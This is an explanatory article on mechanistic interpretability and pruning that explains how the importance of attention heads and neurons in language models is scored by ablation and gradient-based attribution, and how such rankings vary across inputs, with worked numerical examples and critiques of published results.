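# How the importance of attention heads and neurons in language models varies across inputs

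## What does it mean for a head or a neuron to be important on one input?

A large language model such as GPT-2 or Llama predicts text one piece at a time, and hundreds of attention heads and hundreds of thousands of neurons contribute to every prediction. Researchers can estimate how much a prediction depends on each of these units, and the ranking often changes from one text to another. Engineers care about this because a model could run faster if it skipped the units that are unimportant for a given text. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to work out which computations a trained network performs, care because the changes may show whether the network has separate parts with separate jobs. Both groups need a definition of importance, and the usual one leaves open several choices that can change which units count as important.

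### From tokens to a prediction

The models discussed here are decoder-only transformers, which split text into tokens (words or fragments of words) and turn each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. Each layer then adds further vectors to it. The running total at each token is called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel, because it does no processing itself and all layers communicate through it. After the last layer, a matrix converts the vector at the last token into one score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. Softmax turns these logits into probabilities that sum to one.

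Each layer contains an attention layer followed by an MLP block. An attention head moves information from earlier tokens to the current one. In the notation of Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, slightly simplified, a head adds this vector to the residual stream at token *i*:

$$\text{head}(x)_i = \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, x_j W_V W_O$$

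Here $x_j$ is the residual stream at token *j*. The matrices $W_V$ and $W_O$ are the same for every text, and determine what the head reads from $x_j$ and how it adds that to the stream at token *i*. The attention weights $a_{ij}$ are positive and sum to one. The head recomputes them for each text by comparing token *i* with itself and every earlier token.

An MLP neuron works on a single token. It multiplies the residual stream by a fixed input vector, passes the result through a nonlinear function *g* (the simplest common choice replaces negative numbers with zero), and adds a fixed output vector scaled by the outcome:

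$$n_u = g(x \cdot w^{\text{in}}_u), \qquad \text{contribution of neuron } u = n_u\, w^{\text{out}}_u$$

The input vector acts as a pattern detector, and the number $n_u$ is the neuron's activation. Many recent models add a gating term to the formula for $n_u$, but the neuron still contributes its activation times a fixed vector.

Every component contributes by addition, so the logits are a sum with one term for each head, one for each MLP block and one for the original token. Each term is an incomplete measure of importance because it covers only a component's direct contribution. A head in an early layer also changes what every later layer receives, and this indirect effect may be larger. To capture both effects, researchers interfere with the component and rerun the model. There are many components to test. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) counted between 234 and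 1,188 heads and MLP blocks, and between 229,376 and 350,208 neurons, per model in five models of two to four billion parameters.

### Taking a component out

Let $L(x)$ be the model's loss on input *x*, the negative logarithm of the probability it gives to the correct next token. The importance of component *c* on that input is the rise in loss when some other value *a* takes the place of the component's output:

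$$I_c(x) = L(x;\, c \leftarrow a) - L(x)$$

If the probability of the correct token drops from 0.80 to 0.60, the loss rises from 0.22 to 0.51 and the component scores 0.29. The score is negative when the model does better without the component. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, point to attention heads that consistently make the model do worse.

Many studies use the answer margin instead of the loss. For the prompt "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to", the margin is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John", and a component is important if replacing it shrinks the margin. Heimersheim and Nanda trust this measure most. Components add to logits, so the same contribution changes the margin by the same amount whatever the starting logits, whereas adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by one percentage point or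 by forty. The margin also ignores components that only make names in general more likely.

Accuracy is a poor measure of a component's importance on a single input, because ablating most components will not change whether the answer is right. Even over many inputs, accuracy can hide much of a component's effect. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (Huang, 2026) tested GPT-2 small on a copying task, where it scored 99.5%, and on an arithmetic task, where it scored 0.0%. No ablation could lower the arithmetic score, but the log-probability of the right answer could still change on both tasks.

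### What goes in its place

The definition does not specify the replacement value *a*. Zero ablation sets it to zero. Mean ablation uses the component's average output over a set of inputs. Activation patching uses the component's output on one contrasting input.

A component's output is the sum of an average that it adds on every input and a deviation specific to the current input. As *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) explains, zero ablation removes both parts, while mean ablation removes only the deviation. If a head adds the same large constant to the residual stream on every input and later layers depend on that constant, zeroing the head ruins the prediction even though its output carries no information about the input. *Interpreting Affine Recurrence Learning in GPT-style Transformers* (2024) discusses this case and reports something close to it in a small model trained on number sequences,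 where replacing the first-layer heads with their means raised the squared error only from 0.0001 to 0.0002.

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, separate two ways that replacing a component's output can damage the model. The replacement deletes information about the input, which is what an importance score should count. It may also "spoof" the later layers by feeding them a value that belongs to a different input or to no input at all. To keep spoofing low, they search for the constant that hurts the model least. In GPT-2 small, on prompts like the one about John and Mary, the loss under this constant was 11% of the loss under zeroing for the median component, and 33% of the loss under mean ablation. By their argument, most of the damage from zeroing came from the misleading value. The choice of method also changed how the components ranked. Li and Janson compared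 each method's ranking with the one from patching in values from prompts with different names. The rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.59 for zeroing, 0.83 for mean ablation and 0.91 for the best constant.

The choice between zeros and means does not always matter so much. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that knocking out the five heads in Llama-3.1-8B most important for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, cut performance on those problems by 40.6% with zeros and 36.3% with means. The difference is within the spread between repeated runs. When a few heads have very large effects, the cruder method of replacing their outputs with zeros also finds them.

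With activation patching, the contrasting input determines what the score measures. Heimersheim and Nanda use the prompt "The Colosseum is in", which a model completes with "Rome". Patching in outputs from "The Louvre is in" identifies the components that handle the landmark. Patching in outputs from the Italian version of the prompt identifies those that handle the language, and the components that recall the fact may not be detected. The same head on the same input can therefore score high in one experiment and near zero in the other without either result being wrong.

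Measuring a component's importance on one input always involves comparing that input with some set of other inputs, even when a paper gives little detail about the set. If mean ablation used only the one input, the component's average output would equal its actual output, so the ablation would change nothing and every score would be zero. Replacing the output with the best constant fails in the same way if the constant is chosen using only that input.

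### Activation, sensitivity, removal and role

Everyday talk of a component "mattering" runs together several properties that can come apart.

One measure of importance is how strongly the component activates. *Deja Vu* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2023), an early system for skipping heads and neurons depending on the input, treats those with large outputs as important. Attention weights are a worse measure, because a head's weights must sum to one even when nothing relevant precedes the current token. *Analyzing the Structure of Attention in a Transformer Language Model* (Vig and Belinkov, 2019) found that heads in GPT-2 small put 57% of their attention on the first token of the sentence on average, and some put over 97% there, a pattern the paper calls null attention. A large weight in such a head may therefore mean that there was nothing relevant to attend to.

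Sensitivity is the rate at which the output would change if the component's value changed slightly. When a neuron's activation is exactly zero, a small change to it could still change the prediction a lot, but setting it to zero has no effect. A neuron can also be highly active while later layers hardly respond to it. *ShadowLLM* (Akhauri, AbouElhamayed and colleagues, 2024) therefore treats the size of the activation, the size of the gradient and an estimate of the removal effect as separate criteria for what to skip.

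Measuring activity and measuring the effect of removal can pick out different units, even within one head. In *Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information?*, Kadir, Hossain and colleagues (2026) studied how five models copy domain names and IP addresses out of a prompt. They ranked the output dimensions of the relevant heads (which they call neurons, though not in the MLP sense) by how well each dimension's value indicated that the prompt was about a network record, and separately by how much harm zeroing it caused. The two rankings had the same top dimension in only one of the five models.

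The removal effect does not establish a component's role, meaning the computation it carries out. It can understate the role, because models contain backup heads that take over when another head fails. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a study in which backup compensated for about 70% of the lost effect, so the removed head looked much less important than it was. The removal effect can also suggest a role the component does not have. The five heads that mattered most for Huang's copying task clearly affected copying, with a mean effect of 0.41 on fresh examples, against 0.03 for randomly chosen heads. But Huang could not establish that removing them hurt copying more than arithmetic. The first run gave weak evidence of a difference (p = 0.078), and a larger run gave even weaker evidence (p = 0.27). Huang ranks claims about components, from weakest to strongest, as correlation, decodability, the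 effect of an intervention, a specific causal contribution, and a mechanistic role. An importance score on one input supports only a claim about the effect of an intervention.

### One input and the average

Early work on pruning heads mostly asked which ones a model could lose for good, and for that purpose researchers average the scores over a dataset. The average hides the variation between inputs. In this invented example, each number is the rise in loss when the head goes:

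| | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 | Input 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head A | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Head B | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.74 | 0.02 | 0.20 |
| Head C | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

Heads A and B have the same average, but A does a little on every input, while B does a great deal on input 3 and almost nothing on the other three. C has the lowest average, so it is the best head to remove permanently, yet removing B would do less damage on inputs 1, 2 and 4. Li and Subramani separate importance on one input from importance across a task. They first select the top-scoring components for each of 1,000 examples of the task, then identify the components that recur in at least half of those selections.

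Raw scores are also hard to compare across inputs, because some inputs shrink every score at once. Many studies estimate importance from gradients of the loss, which contain a factor of one minus the probability of the correct token, as *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) shows in the related setting of tracing predictions back to training data. When that probability rises from 0.5 to 0.999, the factor falls from 0.5 to 0.001, which alone makes every head and neuron appear 500 times less important. *ConfPO* (2025), a paper on training models from human preferences, also reports smaller gradients for tokens that the model predicts with confidence.

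When the score concerns a single token, the factor is the same for all components, so it doesn't change their order. This is the main reason to compare rankings. In the table, head B ranks third, third, first and third. The variance of these ranks, called the rank variance, is 0.75 for head B and 0.19 for each of the other two heads. Akhauri and colleagues apply the same measure to the heads of a real model across 5,000 inputs.

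Ranks also have defects. Head A drops to second place on input 3 because B's score has risen above A's, even though A's score hasn't changed. Among hundreds of thousands of neurons with scores close to zero, tiny differences in score can move a neuron thousands of places.

A head ranking is also unreliable when the loss used to compute it is close to zero. *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models* (Mishra, 2026) scored attention heads in four models that write out their reasoning before they answer. The reasoning usually states the answer already, so the loss on the final answer tokens was between 0.0001 and 0.004, which left almost nothing for a head to affect. The head rankings from those tokens correlated at only 0.12 to 0.35 with the rankings from the reasoning tokens.

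### What the variation could mean

If careful measurement confirms head B's row in the table, the obvious explanation is that B specialises in something the model needs for input 3 but not for the other inputs. If so, B should score high again on new inputs of the same kind as input 3.

Redundancy could produce the same row. B might do the same work on all four inputs, while another head, D, duplicates that work on inputs 1, 2 and 4. Removing B then has no effect on performance except on input 3, where D is inactive. B is still active on the other three inputs, but its scores there are low because D can substitute for it. Removing B and D together would distinguish redundancy from inactivity, because performance would fall by far more than the sum of the drops from removing each head alone.

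The row may also be noise. Li and Subramani applied two standard methods of estimating patching effects to the same examples, and the component scores had an average rank correlation of only 0.36. Scores for single neurons are even less reliable. In a model with 1.5 billion parameters, Mishra found that removing one neuron typically changed the loss by less than rounding error did, and that rankings from two halves of the data had a correlation of 0.06. A ranking this noisy would differ between inputs even if the model used the same neurons every time.

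## How do gradients give every component an importance score?

Ablation needs a separate run of the model for every component, so a model with 350,000 neurons needs 350,000 runs for one prompt. Scoring each neuron separately at each token takes even more runs. *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) counts 2.7 billion pairs of neuron and token for one prompt of 1,024 tokens in Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters.

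Gradients replace all those runs with one forward pass and one backward pass through the model, which together give every head and neuron a score. A gradient is how fast the loss would rise if one number inside the model rose slightly. Backpropagation, the procedure used to train neural networks, starts at the loss and works back through the layers, computing the gradient for every intermediate value. The resulting scores are only estimates, and some of their errors can look like a change in importance between inputs.

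### A straight-line estimate of removal

Suppose a component's output on some input is a single number $a$, and write $L(a)$ for the loss as a function of that number, with everything else fixed. Zeroing the component changes the loss by

$$L(0) - L(a) = -a\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial a} + \frac{a^2}{2}\,L''(\xi)$$

where the gradient is the one at the current output and $\xi$ is some value between 0 and $a$. This is a Taylor expansion, and dropping its last term leaves the gradient-times-activation score. Geometrically, the score follows the tangent line from the current output down to zero and reads off the loss there. For a vector output, the products add up over the coordinates. A positive result predicts that removal would raise the loss. Much of the pruning literature drops the sign, which gives the version called plainact.

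In an invented model with two components, the outputs $a_1 = 2$ and $a_2 = 0.5$ produce an answer margin of $m = a_1 + 2a_2 = 3$, and the loss is $\log(1 + e^{-m})$. At this margin, the loss falls at a rate of 0.047 per unit of margin. The gradient therefore has size 0.047 for component 1 and 0.095 for component 2, because the margin counts component 2's output twice.

| | Component 1 | Component 2 |
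|---|---|---|
| Output | 2 | 0.5 |
| GradNorm (size of the gradient) | 0.047 | 0.095 |
| Plainact (output times gradient) | 0.095 | 0.047 |
| True rise in loss on removal | 0.265 | 0.078 |

Plainact ranks the components correctly but underestimates both effects, because the loss curve steepens as the margin shrinks, while the tangent line's slope stays constant. GradNorm reverses the ranking because it compares the effects of changing each output by one unit, but removal takes away two units of component 1 and only half a unit of component 2.

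### From optimal brain damage to head gates

Optimal brain damage, a method Yann LeCun and colleagues published in 1989 for deleting parameters, uses the same expansion but keeps the second-order term, which measures curvature. Training pushes the average gradient towards zero, so the first-order term roughly vanishes over the training data as a whole. Calculating the curvature term requires second derivatives.

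*Pruning Convolutional Neural Networks for Resource Efficient Inference* (Molchanov, Tyree and colleagues, 2016) brought the first-order term back for image classifiers. In a fully trained network, the term averages to zero because it is positive on some inputs and negative on others, but it is usually nonzero on a single input. If its values follow a bell curve around zero with standard deviation $\sigma$, their absolute values average $\sigma\sqrt{2/\pi}$, or about $0.8\sigma$. Averaging the absolute values therefore ranks components by how much their first-order effects vary between inputs, so even the averages that engineers use for static pruning contain this variation. In the paper's experiments, optimal brain damage took 30 times as long to compute as this method, although a better implementation could reduce that to 50% longer.

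Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, carried the score over to attention heads. They multiplied each head's output $\text{Att}_h$ by a gate $\xi_h$, which is 1 when the head is on and 0 when it is off, and measured how strongly the loss responds to the gate:

$$I_h = \mathbb{E}_x\left|\frac{\partial L(x)}{\partial \xi_h}\right| = \mathbb{E}_x\left|\text{Att}_h(x)^\top \frac{\partial L(x)}{\partial\, \text{Att}_h(x)}\right|$$

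The two forms are equal by the chain rule, because moving the gate slightly away from 1 rescales the whole output. The absolute value is inside the average so that positive and negative values from different inputs do not cancel.

Michel and colleagues pruned heads in order of increasing $I_h$ from a translation model and from BERT, a 2018 language model that they had trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. They could remove up to 20% of the heads from the translation model and 40% from BERT without noticeable loss, but performance fell sharply beyond that. Removing one head at a time would have suggested that they could prune far more. Of the 96 self-attention heads in the part of the translation model that processes the source sentence, only eight changed translation quality significantly when removed alone, and four of those eight removals improved it.

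The gradient order also worked better than the order from removing each head alone, even though the gradient estimates the effect of removal. This is probably because the removal order relied on translation quality and accuracy, which barely change when one head is removed, whereas the gradient reflects small changes in loss. The ranking also carried over to a second test set from a different domain, where the effects of removing single heads correlated with the original effects at above 0.5.

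### The criteria compared in ShadowLLM

Akhauri and colleagues compared criteria from research on pruning and automated network design to find which ones best identify the heads and neurons a model can skip. In the table, $A$ is a head's output and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss.

| Criterion | Score for a head | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| L2Norm | $\lVert A \rVert_2$ | Size of the output |
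| GradNorm | $\lVert \partial L/\partial A \rVert_2$ | Sensitivity to a small change |
| Plainact | $\lVert A \cdot \partial L/\partial A \rVert_1$ | First-order effect of removal |
| Fisher | mean of $(A \cdot \partial L/\partial A)^2$ | The same products, with large ones weighted more heavily |
| Grasp | $\lVert (H \cdot \partial L/\partial A) \odot A \rVert_1$ | Approximate effect of removal on the size of the gradient |
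| Jacov | covariance of gradients over a batch | How gradients on different inputs vary together |

Jacov cannot be computed from a single input, because a covariance describes how quantities vary together over several examples and one input supplies only one set of gradients. Jacov can guide static pruning, but not the choice of which heads to skip for a particular prompt.

GradNorm can be computed for a single input, but all the heads in a layer add their outputs to the same sum, so they share the gradient of the loss with respect to that sum. GradNorm can distinguish two heads in a layer only through their fixed output matrices $W_O$, which carry the shared gradient back to each head. The score doesn't directly measure what a head added to the residual stream on that input. Akhauri and colleagues used GradNorm to measure rank variance, so their measurement reflects sensitivity rather than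 the effect of removal.

They score neurons differently from heads, replacing the output $A$ with $\theta$, the weights of the neuron's input vector, so plainact becomes $\lVert \theta \cdot \partial L/\partial\theta \rVert_1$. For a neuron that turns negative numbers into zero and has no constant offset, the products of each weight and its gradient add up to exactly the activation times its gradient. But the norm adds the absolute values of these products, so positive and negative products no longer cancel. A neuron can therefore get a high score from its many weights even if removing it would change little, and its score is not comparable with a head's.

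For the static comparison, Akhauri and colleagues averaged each criterion over examples from seven reasoning and language-understanding tasks, then permanently removed the lowest-scoring components of OPT-1.3B, a model with 1.3 billion parameters. Pruning with jacov reliably preserved accuracy on the seven tasks. Jacov did worse on Wikipedia text, measured by perplexity (the exponential of the average loss), while Fisher and plainact held up best. Grasp also did well on the tasks and poorly on perplexity. Akhauri and colleagues suggest that jacov may depend more on the tasks used to compute the scores. Fisher scores led to better pruning when the prompts included worked examples.

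Fisher gave the lowest perplexity until half of the model was removed. But gradients are not available at run time, so a small network has to predict the scores from the input to decide which components to skip. Akhauri and colleagues chose plainact for this because it was easier for the network to learn. The network's predicted Fisher rankings had a correlation below 0.7 with the real ones, and grasp produced about four times as many outliers.

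### Patching scores and the saturation problem

The same approximation works for activation patching. If the replacement is $a'$, the component's output on a contrasting prompt, the estimated change in loss is

$$\hat{\Delta} = (a' - a)^\top\, \frac{\partial L}{\partial a}$$

This is attribution patching, which takes two forward passes, one for each prompt, and one backward pass. Setting $a' = 0$ recovers the gradient-times-activation score.

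*Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed, Rager and Conmy, 2023) applied the formula to edges, the connections through which one component's output reaches a later component. Its method, edge attribution patching (EAP), scores every edge and keeps the highest-scoring ones as the circuit. Across three tasks with known circuits, EAP recovered the known edges better overall than an older method that patches edges one by one. However, in a small model that completes documentation for Python code, the scores explained only 27% of the variance in the true patching effects ($R^2 = 0.27$) and were about twice as large as those effects.

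A larger error arises when the gradient saturates, meaning that it is close to zero at the current output even though a large change in that output would matter. Suppose component 1 in the invented model outputs 8 instead of 2. The margin rises to 9, which makes the answer almost certain, so the gradient shrinks to about 0.0001. Plainact is then 0.001, although removing the component would raise the loss by 0.313, about 300 times as much.

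Saturation in the loss doesn't change the ranking of components, but saturation inside the network can, because it affects only some of them. Kramár and colleagues found many such cases in attention. When a head gives nearly all its attention to one token, small changes to the vectors it uses to compute its attention weights have almost no effect, yet patching in vectors from another prompt can redirect the attention completely. They solve this by recomputing the attention weights exactly and using gradients only for the rest of the model.

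They also describe errors from cancellation. A component may raise the answer margin directly while lowering it through later layers, so its total effect is a small difference between two large numbers. A modest error in either number can then make the estimate far too small. To address this, they repeat the backward pass once for each layer, blocking the gradient through that layer, and average the absolute scores.

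Averaging gradients along a path offers a more general defence against saturation. The integrated-gradients score uses $m$ points between the replacement and the actual output:

$$\hat{\Delta}_{\text{IG}} = (a' - a)^\top\, \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \frac{\partial L}{\partial a}\bigg|_{a' + \frac{k}{m}(a - a')}$$

In the saturated example, with zero as the replacement, the estimate is 0.140 with five points and 0.292 with fifty, compared with the true value of 0.313. Some of the points lie where the loss curve is still steep, so the estimate includes the slope that is missing at the end.

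In *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024) combined this idea with edge attribution patching (EAP) and called the result EAP-IG. To avoid a separate path for every edge, they blended the vectors that enter the first layer on the two prompts, ran the model on five blends and averaged the gradients. They judged circuits in GPT-2 small by faithfulness, the share of the model's performance that remains when every edge outside the circuit carries its value from the contrasting prompt. On a task that requires verbs to agree with their subjects, EAP found no faithful circuit below 1,000 edges. EAP-IG did, because it gave a high score to the connection between the input and the first MLP block. On prompts like the one about John and Mary, both methods levelled off at a faithfulness of about 0.6, while exact patching exceeded 0.8.

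Hanna and colleagues found more mixed results for rankings. EAP-IG scores had correlations above 0.8 with the true patching effects on every task, always higher than those of EAP. But EAP ordered the full list of edges more accurately, and EAP-IG did better only among roughly the top 50. Path averaging can therefore improve the choice of a circuit while making statistics that use every rank less accurate. The straight path can also pass through flat regions, where gradients are near zero. Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *EAP-GP*, found such regions over the first and last fifths of one path. Their method chooses a path that follows the model's gradients, and it improved faithfulness by up to 17.7%.

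Relevance patching (*RelP*; Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) takes the same compute as attribution patching but treats parts of nonlinear operations as constants in the backward pass. The common activation function GELU, for example, multiplies its input $z$ by a factor $\Phi(z)$ that also depends on $z$. An ordinary gradient includes the change in that factor, but RelP holds the factor fixed, so the slope becomes that of a straight line from the origin to the current point. For GELU alone, this line gives the exact effect of setting $z$ to zero, which the ordinary gradient's tangent usually does not. RelP also fixes the divisor in normalisation layers and halves the gradient through the products in gated MLPs.

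RelP improved on attribution patching most for MLP blocks. On 100 pairs of prompts in GPT-2 Large, it raised the correlation with true patching effects from 0.006 to 0.956. For attention outputs in GPT-2 Small, the correlation was already 0.979 with attribution patching and fell to 0.962 with RelP. In the larger Qwen2-7B, RelP reached only 0.55 to 0.62. Li and Subramani use RelP to score single components. They take the gradient on the contrasting prompt, so their scores estimate how much each component's original output would restore the answer.

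Adding the curvature term that the first-order score leaves out can also improve the estimate. In *When Attribution Patching Lies*, Zhang and Wang (2026) compute this term with one additional backward pass. In the original two-component example, it raises the estimate for component 1 from 0.095 to 0.185, closer to the true 0.265. They found that most of the error comes from how the network responds after the component, and hardly any from the component's own nonlinearity. Curvature measured through the whole network was 2 to 66 times the local curvature, and the two were almost uncorrelated.

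These errors can change which heads seem important. In GPT-2 small, one head that detects repeated names ranked 7th by true effect but 27th by attribution patching. The correction moved it up to 12th. A five-step version of the correction reduced the average error on that model's five most important heads from 18% to 3% of the range of true effects. On factual recall in Llama-3.1-8B, the same procedure only reduced the error from 53% to 49%.

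### Removing many neurons at once

Each of these scores describes the effect of removing one component while all the others stay in place. Engineers who want a faster model remove thousands together, and each removal changes the scores of the components that remain. In the two-component example, component 2 has a plainact score of 0.047. Removing component 1 lowers the margin to 1, where the loss curve is steeper, and raises component 2's score to 0.269. Removing both components raises the loss by 0.645, almost twice the sum of their separate effects. *Greedy-Gnorm* (2026), a method for pruning heads, recomputes the scores after every removal, but this is too slow for a model that must choose its neurons again for each token.

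In *Attribution-Based Sparse Activation in Large Language Models* (MLSys 2026), Song, Yin and colleagues try to correct for the interdependence in a single calculation. They began by noting that the size of a neuron's output is an unreliable guide to its importance. The older OPT-6.7B lost less than 5% of its accuracy on a test of everyday physical knowledge with more than 60% of its neurons switched off, but Llama-3-8B and the 2.7-billion-parameter Phi-2 lost a great deal with fewer than 20% off. Almost no neurons in these newer models output exactly zero, so switching off nearly any neuron removes some output.

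Their basic score is $x_i\,\partial F/\partial x_i$, where $x_i$ is a neuron's output and $F$ is the log-probability of the next token that the model generates. They keep the sign, so neurons that lower this probability go first. Switching off a neuron in one layer can reorder the scores in a later layer, and the wrong neurons may then go there too. Song and colleagues define the error as the resulting change in the total score of the neurons that go in the later layer. It is zero if the selection stays the same and largest if the selection changes completely. They derive an upper bound that depends only on quantities in the earlier layer:

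$$0 \le \text{error}_i \le |x_i|\,\sqrt{\sum_k \left(\frac{\partial F}{\partial x_k}\right)^2}$$

The sum runs over all neurons in the earlier layer. In Phi-2, the errors clustered near the middle of this range, at 0.467 of the maximum, so Song and colleagues add half of the upper bound to each neuron's score. They compute all the corrections from gradients they already have.

The derivation assumes that the scores in the earlier layer add up to the same total as those in the later layer. In general, this holds only if scaling the earlier layer's outputs scales the later layer's outputs by the same factor, which is not true of attention or normalisation.

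The correction can also be much larger than the score it adjusts. The square root is the same for every neuron in a layer, so the correction is proportional to the size of the neuron's output. In Phi-2, which has 10,240 MLP neurons per layer, the correction is about 50 times as large as the original score for a neuron with a gradient of typical size. By this formula, the corrected ranking within a layer should stay close to a ranking by output size.

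The corrected score nevertheless did better than output size in the experiments. The table gives results on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, at the highest level of removal that Song and colleagues count as reducing accuracy by less than 5%. The results are BLEU scores, which measure the overlap between generated and reference answers on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Model | Neurons off | Full model | Corrected score | Uncorrected score | Output size |
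|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 60% | 26.5 | 21.7 | 3.6 | 12.0 |
| Phi-2 | 60% | 33.9 | 28.3 | 21.0 | 23.5 |
| Gemma-2B | 70% | 10.7 | 5.3 | 0.3 | 2.8 |
| MobiLlama-0.5B | 70% | 5.5 | 4.1 | 1.2 | 1.7 |

The headline result is an accuracy loss of less than 5% with 70% of neurons turned off. The 5% can only mean BLEU points, and even then Phi-2 and Gemma-2B lose slightly more. For Gemma-2B, that is half of its score. MobiLlama-0.5B starts at 5.5 BLEU, so it could hardly lose more than 5 points. The most convincing result is for Llama-3-8B with 60% of neurons turned off. It keeps about four fifths of its score, compared with less than half when the neurons to remove are chosen by output size.

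The uncorrected gradient score did worse than output size on all four models, so a score that estimates single removals well can be a poor guide when most of a layer is removed at once. The sign of the score was useful for small removals. With 10% of neurons off, using the corrected score raised Llama-3-8B's result from 26.5 to 29.3 and Phi-2's from 33.9 to 36.7, which fits the idea that some neurons made the answer less likely.

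The effect of turning components off also depends on their type and the task. At 70% removal, Phi-2 scored 29.7 when only MLP neurons were turned off and 24.1 when only attention heads were. Performance dropped far more on German-to-English translation, where Qwen2.5-7B fell from 48.7 to 13.8 with 30% of its neurons off, although the other criteria led to even lower scores.

Song and colleagues remove the same share of neurons from every layer because their correction varies in size between layers, which makes scores from different layers hard to compare. Akhauri and colleagues, whose plainact scores lack this correction, got better results by ranking the components of all layers together. Song and colleagues run the backward pass only in advance, to compute scores on a sample of text. They then train a small network to predict from the model's current state which neurons to keep.

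## How much do attention-head rankings change between inputs?

Deciding prompt by prompt which attention heads to skip is worthwhile only if the right choice varies between prompts. The main evidence that it does is one measurement by Akhauri and colleagues, who ranked the 768 heads of OPT-1.3B, a model Meta released in 2022, on 5,000 inputs. Some heads kept almost the same position throughout, while others moved by about a hundred places.

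### Rank variance by hand

Rank variance measures how far a head strays from its own average position. Let $r_h(x_m)$ be the rank of head *h* on input *m*, with 1 for the highest score, and let $\bar r_h$ be its average rank over *M* inputs. Then

$$V_h = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\bigl(r_h(x_m) - \bar r_h\bigr)^2$$

The square root of $V_h$ is the head's typical distance from its average rank, in places.

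The table gives invented scores for six heads on three inputs, with the ranks in parentheses. The coefficient of variation is the standard deviation of a head's scores divided by their average.

| Head | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 | Rank variance | Coefficient of variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.900 (1) | 0.300 (1) | 0.600 (1) | 0 | 0.41 |
| Q | 0.200 (2) | 0.020 (3) | 0.200 (2) | 0.22 | 0.61 |
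| R | 0.100 (3) | 0.100 (2) | 0.100 (3) | 0.22 | 0 |
| S | 0.012 (4) | 0.010 (6) | 0.011 (5) | 0.67 | 0.07 |
| T | 0.011 (5) | 0.012 (4) | 0.010 (6) | 0.67 | 0.07 |
| U | 0.010 (6) | 0.011 (5) | 0.012 (4) | 0.67 | 0.07 |

Head Q ranks second, third and second, so its average rank is 2.33. The squared distances from that average are 0.11, 0.44 and 0.11, and their mean is 0.22.

To judge whether a rank variance is large, compare it with the value for a random ranking. If a head were equally likely to land on any of *N* positions, its rank variance would be

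$$V_{\text{random}} = \frac{N^2 - 1}{12}$$

If heads were ranked at random, the variance of a head's rank would be 2.92 for six heads, 85.25 for the 32 heads in one layer of OPT-1.3B, and about 49,150 for all 768 heads in its 24 layers. For the 768 heads, that is a standard deviation of about 222 places.

### The measurement in OPT-1.3B

The 5,000 inputs came from seven tests, mostly of common sense, reading and elementary science, with five solved examples before each question. Akhauri and colleagues scored the heads by GradNorm, the size of each head's gradient. They plotted each head on a logarithmic axis marked from 1 to 10,000, and the highest values are in the early and late layers.

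A head with a rank variance of 1 is typically one place from its average rank, and a head with a variance of 10,000 is typically 100 places away. Even the second head tends to stay in one part of the ranking, because its variance is a fifth of the random value. The plot also has the labels "Random Activation" and "Power-Law Activation", which the paper does not explain.

The paper is also unclear about whether it ranks heads within each layer or all together, but the variances on the axis run into the thousands, which is possible only if all 768 heads share one ranking. A head's rank varies most when the head comes first on half of the inputs and last on the other half. That produces a variance of 240.25 among the 32 heads in a layer and about 147,000 among all 768.

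Akhauri and colleagues conclude that a model should choose its heads again for each input. Their measurement doesn't establish this, because it combines variation between tasks with variation within a task:

$$V_h = \text{average variance within a task} + \text{variance of the task averages}$$

The paper reports only the total variance in a head's rank, which doesn't separate variation between tasks from variation within them. Suppose a head ranks 50th on every prompt from half of the tasks and 250th on every prompt from the others. Its rank variance is 10,000, and engineers could choose one fixed set of heads for each task. The variance would also be 10,000 if the head alternated between 50th and 250th place within every task, but engineers would then have to choose again for each prompt.

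The inputs are also fairly uniform. They are all English test questions with the same number of examples, so the results may not carry over to a mixture of code, conversation and long documents. The paper describes the importance of both heads and neurons as variable, but it plots rank variance only for heads.

### Movement that means little

In the invented table, heads S, T and U have the highest rank variances, although their scores never differ by more than 0.002. Head Q's score falls to a tenth of its usual value on input 2, but its rank variance is only a third of theirs because R is the only head with a score close enough to overtake it.

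Real models contain many heads that could swap places in this way. *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs* (Sandoval-Segura, Wang et al., 2026) found that more than 12% of heads are inactive on average. In OPT-1.3B, 12% would be 92 heads. If removing any of these heads had almost no effect, tiny differences would decide their order, and random swaps among them would give each a rank variance of about 705. GradNorm might not rank inactive heads close together, because the loss can be sensitive to a head that contributes nothing. But any large group of heads with similar gradients would cause the same problem.

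Heads near the top or bottom of a ranking have the opposite problem, because their ranks can't vary much even if their scores do. The rank variance of a head with average rank $\bar r$ cannot exceed $(\bar r - 1)(N - \bar r)$. Among 768 heads, the limit is 6,822 for an average rank of 10, compared with about 147,000 in the middle. Head P in the table has a rank variance of zero even though its score is three times as high on input 1 as on input 2. This limit could partly explain the layer pattern in OPT-1.3B. If heads in the middle layers rank mostly near the top or bottom, they will have lower rank variance even if their scores vary as much as other heads' scores.

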